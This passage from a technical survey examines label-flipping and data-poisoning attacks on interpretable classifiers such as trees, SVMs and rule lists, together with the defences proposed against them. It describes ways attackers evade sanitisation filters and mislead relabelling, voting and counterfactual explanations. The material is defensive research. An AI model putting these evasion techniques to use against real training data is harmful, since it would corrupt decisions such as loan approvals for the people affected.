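
Each of the five filters removes the most unusual 5% of each class. The first measures an example's distance from its class average, and the second measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. The third removes examples that a preliminary model fits badly, the fourth removes those that lie outside the data's main directions of variation, and the fifth removes those that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

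An attacker can defeat the neighbour filter by adding several copies of the same example, since each copy then has close neighbours. Koh and colleagues prove that using copies need not weaken the attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression if the filters allow a fixed, convex region for each class. Any weights that an attacker can produce with many different examples can then also be produced with copies of two, one from each class, using no more examples in total. The proof allows fractional numbers of copies, which a real attacker has to round. Small random changes to the copies would stop a defender from removing them as duplicates.

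By adding examples equal to 3% of the training set, these attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron e-mails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. On the Dogfish photographs, error rose from 1% to 8%. The attacks hardly affected a model that separates the digits 1 and 7, a task for which earlier work had proved that two of the filters give strong protection. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could evade the filters, so testing with only those attacks would have made the filters look safe.

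These results do not transfer directly to readable models or to label flipping. The Enron model had 5,116 features and the IMDB model 89,527, and the attacker could write whole examples. An employee who can change only labels cannot add copies, but could flip the labels of an entire group of similar loans. Neighbour relabelling would then leave the false labels in place, because each loan's neighbours would have the same false label.

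### Training against a simulated attacker

Another approach is to leave the data alone and train a model that does not depend too much on any one label. In FLORAL, by Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, an SVM learns while a simulated attacker keeps flipping the most influential labels. An SVM can be described by one number $\lambda_i$ for each training example, and a larger number means more influence on the boundary. FLORAL solves

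$$\min_{\lambda}\; \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\tilde y_i\tilde y_j K_{ij} - \sum_i \lambda_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \tilde y_i\lambda_i = 0, \quad 0 \leq \lambda_i \leq C$$

Here $K_{ij}$ measures how similar examples $i$ and $j$ are, and $C$ limits the influence of any one example. The labels $\tilde y$ are the training labels after the simulated attacker has flipped the $k$ labels with the largest $\lambda_i$. This is a bilevel problem with the usual roles reversed, since the learner solves the outer problem and the attacker solves the inner one. The inner problem only requires sorting the $\lambda_i$, so it is much easier than a real attacker's problem, which involves retraining the model.

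In each round, FLORAL ranks the examples by $\lambda_i$ and flips $k$ labels chosen at random from the top $2k$. It then takes one gradient step on the flipped labels and moves the values of $\lambda$ back into the permitted range. If a real attacker has already flipped one of these labels, the simulated flip corrects it. On Moon, an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the real attacker's flips.

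Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with a plain SVM and with neighbour relabelling. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy on clean test data at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Data | Labels flipped | Plain SVM | Relabelling, then SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | None | 96.8 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| Moon | 10% | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Moon | 20% | 77.1 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
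| Moon | 25% | 71.7 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | None | 99.2 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 10% | 92.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 25% | 74.1 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| IMDB | None | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| IMDB | 25% | 88.9 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| IMDB | 40% | 85.8 | 70.6 | 86.4 |

FLORAL lost almost no accuracy on clean labels and helped most on Moon and MNIST at high flip rates. On IMDB it was barely better than the plain SVM. With 40% of labels flipped, both SVMs beat RoBERTa, a neural network that reached only 77.2% accuracy, by nearly the same margin. Bal and colleagues emphasise FLORAL's lead over RoBERTa, but both SVMs used features extracted from RoBERTa, apparently after it had trained on correct labels.

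Relabelling protected the digits well when 10% of labels were flipped, but on IMDB with 40% flipped it was 15 points worse than no defence. If the attacker has flipped most of the labels in a region, relabelling spreads the error to the rest. Bal and colleagues set the threshold between 75% and 95% instead of at 50%, so they did not test Paudice and colleagues' exact method. The nine-point loss on clean Moon data disappeared with a different SVM setting.

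None of the flips was designed to defeat FLORAL. On Moon, the attacker flipped the labels of the points furthest from a linear model's boundary. On MNIST, the flips followed the same rule as FLORAL's simulated attacker, which may have favoured the defence. FLORAL also did better than a plain SVM against alfa-tilt, an attack by Xiao and colleagues that rotates the boundary. With 25% of labels flipped on Moon, FLORAL scored 82.4% and the SVM 72.2%. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks may be harder to resist. For Moon, they also tried several sizes of simulated attack and chose the best, which a defender could not do without clean data.

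The SVMs in these tests are not readable, because they score a new example by comparing it with up to hundreds or thousands of training examples. The same training problem would work with a linear model with one weight per feature, but Bal and colleagues did not test one.

*Online AutoML* (2026) also tested adversarial training, which trains a model against a simulated attacker, on models that learn from a stream of data. It found no consistent improvement across classifiers. One was a Hoeffding adaptive tree, a decision tree that grows as new examples arrive. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 94.2% without label flips and 5.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.4. These figures add up to 100%, and the tree's other scores also fit a model that gives every example the same answer. The tree had apparently learned nothing useful even from the clean labels, so the result is weak evidence about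 whether the defence works.

### Trees that can change their training labels

*Robust Optimal Classification Trees under Noisy Labels* (Blanco, Japón and Puerto, 2020) presents a method that can change labels while building a tree. Each split is a linear SVM, and the method optimises all the splits together. At each split, the objective includes $c_1$ times each example's hinge loss, plus a fixed penalty $c_2$ for each label flipped.

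Suppose an example has a margin of −2 at some split, so its hinge loss is 3. Keeping the label adds $3c_1$ to the objective. Flipping the label changes the margin to +2 and the loss to zero, so flipping adds only $c_2$. The optimiser therefore flips the label if $c_2$ is below $3c_1$. An example with any margin below −1 adds at most $c_2$, so the option to relabel has the same effect as a loss that levels off for very negative margins, like the non-convex losses that help linear models tolerate noise.

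Blanco and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets with 208 to 690 examples, using only a quarter of each for training. They flipped labels at random. Averaging their results over the eight data sets gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Tree | Features in each split | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | One | 77.9 | 72.4 | 67.8 | 61.6 |
| Optimal | One | 78.1 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
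| Optimal | Several | 80.1 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| Optimal, with relabelling | Several | 82.4 | 78.5 | 75.6 | 71.5 |

The relabelling tree was the most accurate on average at every noise rate, but it was not clearly the most robust. Between no flips and 40% flips, its accuracy fell by 10.9 points, while that of the optimal tree with ordinary one-feature splits fell by 10.4. It was already more accurate than that tree on clean labels. It lost less accuracy than the other tree that combines features, but its SVM splits could explain this as well as the relabelling could, because Blanco and colleagues did not test the same tree without relabelling.

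The relabelling tree is also hard to read. It can have seven splits, each a weighted sum of all the features, so on sonar data with 60 features it can contain up to 427 numbers. The optimal tree with one-feature splits has at most eight leaves, and at 40% noise it was six points more accurate than the greedy tree. ConTree's search for the best one-feature splits gave no such advantage in the experiment on synthetic data, so the benefit may depend on the data or on the small training sets. The solver had only 30 seconds per tree, so it may not have found the optimal tree every time.

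Blanco and colleagues did not test flips chosen by an attacker, which could make relabelling harm the defender. If an attacker flips three labels in the bank's leaf of five, restoring the true labels takes three changes, but giving all five the false label takes only two. An optimiser that penalises each change would tend to select the false label.

### Dropping suspect examples during training

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence for a model that summarises the training data with a few typical examples, called centroids. A new example takes the label of the nearest centroid. A person can follow such a prediction if there are few centroids and the features are meaningful.

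In the defended version, each centroid also has a radius. Training treats any example outside the radius of its nearest centroid as suspect and largely ignores it when adjusting that centroid. A suspect example still counts as an error, so the model cannot improve its score by rejecting everything. The method then removes centroids and their examples if this lowers the error on a trusted set, which was 8% the size of the training set.

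The researchers' attack groups the training data into clusters and flips just over half of the labels in each of the smallest ones. Most labels in those clusters are then false, so the defender can't tell from the clusters alone which labels are wrong and needs a trusted set of correct labels from outside.

Under this attack, dropping suspect examples lowered the centroid model's test error by up to two or three points. The defended model also outperformed the trees, boosted trees and SVMs in the comparison. Tavallali and colleagues report finding up to 70% of the flipped labels, with a "true positive" rate of 50% to 60%, which appears to be the share of flagged examples that were flipped. For example, if 100 of 1,000 labels were flipped, a method that found 70 of them at a rate of 55% would also discard about 57 correct ones. About 3.4% of the remaining labels (30 of 873) would still be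 flipped.

Bal and colleagues got much worse results with this defence. It reached at most 69% accuracy in distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, even with clean labels. These digits are very easy to tell apart, so poor settings or a faulty implementation are more likely causes than a weakness in the idea.

### Many forests and one vote

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) divides the training data among up to 21 random forests and takes a majority vote. A hash of each record's features determines its group, and each forest receives an equal share of every group. The hash ignores the label, which is also a requirement when dividing data for a certified vote.

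Every forest still has about the same share of wrong labels as the full data set, but the errors are now on different examples. Suppose each forest repeated the label of the training record most similar to the applicant. With 20% of labels flipped at random, one forest would be wrong 20% of the time. If the true labels nearby all agreed, a vote of three forests would be wrong about 10% of the time and a vote of 21 about 0.1%. Real forests copy single labels less directly, so the gain from voting is smaller.

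Anisetti and colleagues found that random label flips could seriously harm an ordinary random forest on tabular data with two classes, and that even their smallest ensemble protected against this. Random changes to the features had almost no effect. Random flips are much milder with ten classes, as in Khan and Abusaqer's image data, which may explain why their results seem to contradict the harm found here.

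The ensemble's designers tested it only against random corruption. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can defeat a vote by making most of the labels wrong in a group of similar records, much as Timber did to bagging on the Musk2 data.

Voting also makes the model harder to understand. If each of the 21 forests has 100 trees, the full model has 2,100. A bank could instead train 21 trees, each three levels deep, on separate parts of its records, but explaining one decision would still involve up to 63 tests. The same refusal might also result from different tests in different trees. A determined reader could check the whole vote if there were only three trees, but three would protect much less than 21.

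### What a fair test requires

Koh and colleagues' results show why a defence needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. A test should also include the same number of random flips, to show whether the defence works only against random errors and not against poisoning. The table compares the studies of defences on these two points and on their use of trusted data.

| Study | Did the attacker know the defence? | Random flips tested? | Trusted data |
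|---|---|---|---|
| Paudice and colleagues | No | No | 100 examples, as many as in training |
| Dey and Islam | In some tests, with limited powers | No | None, but a public image model |
| Bal and colleagues | No | No | True flip rate used to set up rival defences |
| Blanco and colleagues | No attacker | Yes | None reported |
| Tavallali and colleagues | Knew the type of model, not the filtering | Yes, to compare attacks | 8% of the training set's size |
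| Anisetti and colleagues | No attacker | Yes | None |

Researchers should state how much trusted data the defender has, and compare the defence with a model trained on that data alone. They should also retune the model's settings after the corruption, as a real defender might. Koh and colleagues instead fixed the SVM's penalty in advance using clean data. They warn that a larger penalty can make a model easier to poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, however, found that retuning the penalty on trusted data reduced the damage, so the effect of a setting depends on how the defender chooses it.

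Defences need to be tested at several budgets because their ranking can change from one budget to another. In Bal and colleagues' tests on the digits 1 and 7, relabelling was almost level with FLORAL at 10% flips but more than three points behind at 25%. Dey and Islam's main experiments used only a 3% budget. Accuracy on clean labels also matters, since a defence that lowers accuracy by nine points when there is no attack may do more harm than the attacks it prevents. All the studies in the table measured accuracy on clean labels in some form.

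None of these studies meets every requirement, and none tests a defence for a short, readable tree or a rule list against label flips chosen to defeat it. Such a test would be computationally feasible for a short tree, because the attacker can treat relabelling and training as a single learning algorithm and run the plain greedy search on it.

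## Whether a readable structure itself protects a model

A short decision tree or a model with few weights cannot memorise many individual wrong labels, which helps against scattered random errors. This limit helps much less against an attacker, who may need to change only one rule that many predictions share. Reading the model will not always reveal the change, because a wrong rule can look as sensible as the right one.

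### Less room to memorise errors

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures memorisation in neural networks by how strongly predictions depend on the recorded labels among examples of the same true class. A leaf in a decision tree gives all its examples the same prediction, so it cannot reproduce one wrong label without also giving that label to the other examples in the leaf.

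Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, limit how much of its training data a tree can store by counting the possible trees. A tree with $\ell$ leaves has $\ell-1$ splits. Each split tests one of $d$ yes-or-no features in one of two directions, and each leaf predicts one of two classes. If $C_{\ell-1}$ is the number of possible shapes, the number of trees is at most

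$$C_{\ell-1}\,(2d)^{\ell-1}\,2^{\ell}$$

With 20 features and four leaves, there are about 5.1 million possible trees, so the learned tree holds at most about 22 bits of information about its training data. It therefore can't store a list of which 30 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, which takes about 190 bits.

Hsu and colleagues derived this limit to study privacy, and it does not cap the damage from wrong labels. An attacker only needs to make training select a worse tree from the 5.1 million, and that tree does not have to store a list of errors. At the bank, three flipped labels are enough to replace the strict rule with the lenient one.

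### From noisy labels to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that random label noise leads analysts to simpler models, which are often as accurate as complex ones. The argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class that performs almost as well as the best one. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set.

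The argument starts with the effect of label noise on a model's measured error. If a rule's prediction differs from a random record's label with probability $R_\eta$, its 0-1 loss has variance $R_\eta(1-R_\eta)$. For the bank's strict rule, this variance is 0.05 on clean labels, 0.18 at 20% noise and 0.24 at 40%.

A higher variance makes the training error a poorer guide to the error on new examples. Suppose $N$ models are truly near the best, and $\sigma^2$ is the highest variance among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each of these models satisfies

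$$L - \hat L \;\leq\; \frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{N}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}}$$

where $\hat L$ is the error on $n$ training examples and $L$ is the expected error on new ones. With 1,000 examples, 1,000 good models and 95% confidence, 20% noise raises this limit from about 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points if the strict rule's variance is the highest.

An analyst who uses cross-validation will notice the larger gap and try a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this choice on four data sets. As they flipped more labels at random, cross-validation selected shallower greedy trees.

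Finally, good models make up a larger share of simpler model classes. Allowing another level of splits multiplies the number of possible trees, but most of the new ones are bad. Semenova and colleagues prove this under several assumptions, including that every leaf of every good tree classifies clearly more examples correctly than incorrectly. They also measured the share on 19 data sets, and it fell as trees went from one to seven levels deep or linear models went from one to four features.

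Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it. Any ball of radius $\delta$ inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple, accurate model, and a larger set has room for more such balls. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, a seven-leaf tree reached about 72% test accuracy, the same as boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that the argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simple class approximates the complex one well.

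This explains well why readable models often give up little accuracy on noisy records, but it is weaker evidence that they resist corruption. Simplifying can remove a correct rule. If the bank reduced its tree from two splits to one, for example, it would stop checking debts. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. They randomly flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, and the number of good trees rose on average.

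The argument can fail at the cross-validation step when an attacker chooses the errors. If the attacker mislabels most of a group of similar borrowers, the held-out records contain the same false pattern, so the model predicts their labels well and the analyst has no reason to simplify it.

### One changed rule, many changed predictions

A model with few rules applies each one to many people. In the earlier example with 11 loans, flipping any one of five labels made the tree split on debt instead of income, which could change the reasons for every decision.

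Hsu and colleagues prove that single rule lists have a related weakness when someone alters a trained model's inputs. The bank's rule list correctly approves 65 of its 100 past borrowers. Changing only the missed-payments entry on those 65 applications would make the list refuse them all, raising the error from 5% to 70%. This 65-point increase equals the minimum given by the theorem. In tests on three data sets, changing one yes-or-no feature per record lowered the accuracy of every tree but one by at least 60 points.

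These results show that short trees and rule lists can be fragile, but not that complex models are safer. Hsu and colleagues did not prove a matching result for forests or neural networks, which can also fail when someone alters their inputs.

They propose keeping many near-best models and switching to another after an attack. They computed Rashomon sets of roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million trees on six data sets, then altered inputs to fool the best tree in each. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to be more accurate on the altered inputs, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six data sets.

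A replacement model can improve on the attacked model's error only by as much as the two disagree on the altered inputs, so disagreement is necessary, but it does not guarantee a full recovery. In a test with ten concept bottleneck models, altered animal photographs lowered the attacked model's accuracy from 97% to 44%. The other nine averaged 62% on the same photographs.

### Would switching work against poisoned data?

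These robustness results all concern inputs altered at test time, not corrupted training labels. The attacks did not alter the training data, so the same trees remained in the Rashomon set. Poisoning changes the set, because membership depends on how many training labels each tree gets wrong.

Hsu and colleagues also have a theorem about changed training data, which limits how far the set can move. If $K$ of $n$ examples change, the error rate of every model changes by at most $K/n$, and so does the lowest error rate. A model within $\varepsilon$ of the best on clean data is therefore within

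$$\varepsilon + \frac{2K}{n}$$

of the best on the corrupted data. This holds for any changes, including ones chosen by an attacker. Their experiment used random changes to up to 6% of the records, and every original tree stayed in the set when they raised the tolerance by this amount.

In the bank example, flipping three of the 100 labels could push a good rule at most six points further behind the best one. The strict rule ends up only one point behind the lenient rule, so a bank that kept every rule within one point of the best would still have the strict rule.

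*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for removed records. If the tolerance is large enough, the full data's Rashomon set contains the best tree for the data without a given group of records. So if an attacker added that group, the operator already has the tree that the clean data would have produced, even without knowing which records are false. A tolerance of six points is enough for 30 false records out of 1,000.

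For switching to work, the tolerance must be large enough to keep a good tree but small enough to exclude most bad ones. This becomes difficult at the attack budgets in many published papers. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels, the guarantee requires 20 extra percentage points of tolerance. On the FICO data, where the best models are right about 72% of the time, such a set would include trees that barely beat guessing.

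The operator also has to notice the attack and identify a better tree. Both can be done with trusted labels for only the cases where the candidate trees disagree. The corrupted labels cannot be used for this, because they made the wrong tree look best. The bank's two rules disagree on five past loans, and rechecking those five outcomes would expose all three false labels.

With thousands of candidate models, the disagreements may cover too many records to check. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the different sets of predictions from near-best models disagree on average. For a tolerance of one point, the limit rises from 13% to 38% of the examples when the best model's error on the recorded labels rises from 5% to 23%.

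An operator could instead combine the models. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses a committee of near-best models to decide which examples people should label next, and argues that the models' diversity protects against noise. But a consistent false pattern in the labels could mislead most of the committee, as it could with a vote of many forests.

Keeping many models also creates a privacy risk if the operator publishes them. Hsu and colleagues found that an outsider could reconstruct more of the training data as the number of published trees grew. Most of the computed attacks in earlier sections assume that the attacker already has this data.

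### Can people spot poisoning by reading the model?

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues argue that "understandable models have understandable flaws". In their experience, users rarely accept the first readable model they see, because they notice problems they want to fix. Users could plausibly catch some kinds of poisoning this way. For example, if an attack made a credit model count savings against an applicant, a loan officer who read the model would probably object.

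Other changes would be much harder to see. The lenient rule that the bank's tree learns after three label flips looks like a reasonable policy, and nothing in the tree shows that a rule about debt is missing.

A reader also cannot assume that a clean model will use every important feature, so the absence of a familiar one is weak evidence of tampering. For example, one FICO feature measures the share of their credit limits that borrowers have used. Randomly shuffling its values raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but did not affect an additive model of similar accuracy.

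Experiments with people give little support to the idea that transparency makes errors easier to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in number of features and in whether people could see how they worked. Participants were better at predicting the output of a clear model with few features. But seeing inside the model made them worse at noticing and correcting its sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. The experiments did not involve poisoned data, but someone looking for poisoning in a model would face a similar task.

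A fault in the data may become visible only across many predictions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested whether explanations contain enough information to reveal that a data set had missing values. Some of the explanations came from additive models, which give each feature its own readable curve. A simulated user could detect the problem, but its accuracy dropped when it saw ten or fewer examples. The researchers plotted 1,000 examples together for the human participants. A loan officer who reviews one refusal at a time would be unlikely to notice such a fault.

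People may do better by inspecting the data. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), people looking at CIFAR-10 images filtered out 91.67% of the examples that an attacker had poisoned by changing only the label, but did little better than chance when the attacker had changed only the features. The first result probably does not extend to loan records, because a person can see that a photograph labelled "deer" shows a truck but cannot tell from a loan record that the label "defaulted" is false.

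No published study appears to have tested whether people can tell a poisoned tree, rule list or scoring system from a clean one. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes such a test for image classifiers, in which 15 people marked 50 classifiers as poisoned or clean, using either maps of important pixels or a tool for probing the model. A similar study could give credit officers pairs of trees, one trained on clean records and the other on records with some labels deliberately flipped.

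### Poisoned explanations

An attacker may want to change the explanations of a model's predictions as well as the predictions themselves. For a refused applicant, a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would lead to approval, such as a certain amount of extra savings. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) show in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* how adding training records can make the required change larger.

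Suppose a linear SVM uses only savings to decide who gets a loan. Every past defaulter had at most 2,000 dollars and every borrower who repaid had at least 4,000, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 3,000. A refused applicant with 1,000 dollars needs 2,000 more to be approved. If an attacker adds one defaulter with savings of 2,800, the boundary moves to 3,400 and the applicant needs 2,400 more. The added record looks unremarkable, since the original model would have refused that borrower too.

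The general attack takes refused examples near the decision boundary and finds the smallest changes that would get them approved. It then adds records with the unfavourable label at or beyond the points those changes reach. Artelt and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets, using DiCE, a common tool for finding counterfactuals, to produce the recommendations. The table gives the median increase in the size of the recommended change, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the features, at a poisoning level of 10%.

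| Data | Linear SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 7.59 | 4.90 | 1.93 |
| Diabetes | 2.23 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Crime rates | 9.45 | 6.85 | 6.65 |

The linear SVM had the largest increase in cost on all three data sets. On the credit records it used only seven features, few enough for a person to read. The models may have started from different costs, so these figures do not prove that linear models are more vulnerable, but they provide no evidence that simplicity protected the SVM.

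The attack was less reliable against FACE, a method that looks for realistic changes. Even at a 40% poisoning level, the recommended change became slightly easier to make in three of nine tests. Two standard outlier detectors found fewer of the poisoned records than flagging records at random at the same rate would have.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models* (Zhang, Gao and Su, 2021) attacks maps that highlight the features most important to a neural network's prediction. Its bilevel attack moves the map for one chosen example towards a false map while trying to keep the prediction the same. The poison typically made up less than 10% of the training data. On medical records of older women, the overlap between the features the attacked map highlighted and those the attacker wanted was 0.40 for one type of map and 0.08 for another, where 1 is a perfect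 match. The attack therefore succeeded only in part, and the reported scores do not show how often the predictions stayed the same.

These maps come from a separate method, so they can misrepresent how the network reaches its answer. A short tree avoids this problem because its tests are the whole calculation. Reading them gives a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the model does. But if the tree was poisoned, the rule it learned is wrong, and a faithful explanation accurately describes that wrong rule. The applicant's counterfactual is also faithful to a wrong rule, since the poisoned model does require 2,400 dollars more.

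A linear model's weights also explain its predictions faithfully, even when poisoning has changed which weights are largest, as in the experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. In a concept bottleneck model, leakage can make even the explanation unfaithful. A bank can check that a tree's explanation is faithful by working through the splits by hand, but to check that the splits are correct, it needs outcomes that the attacker could not have changed.
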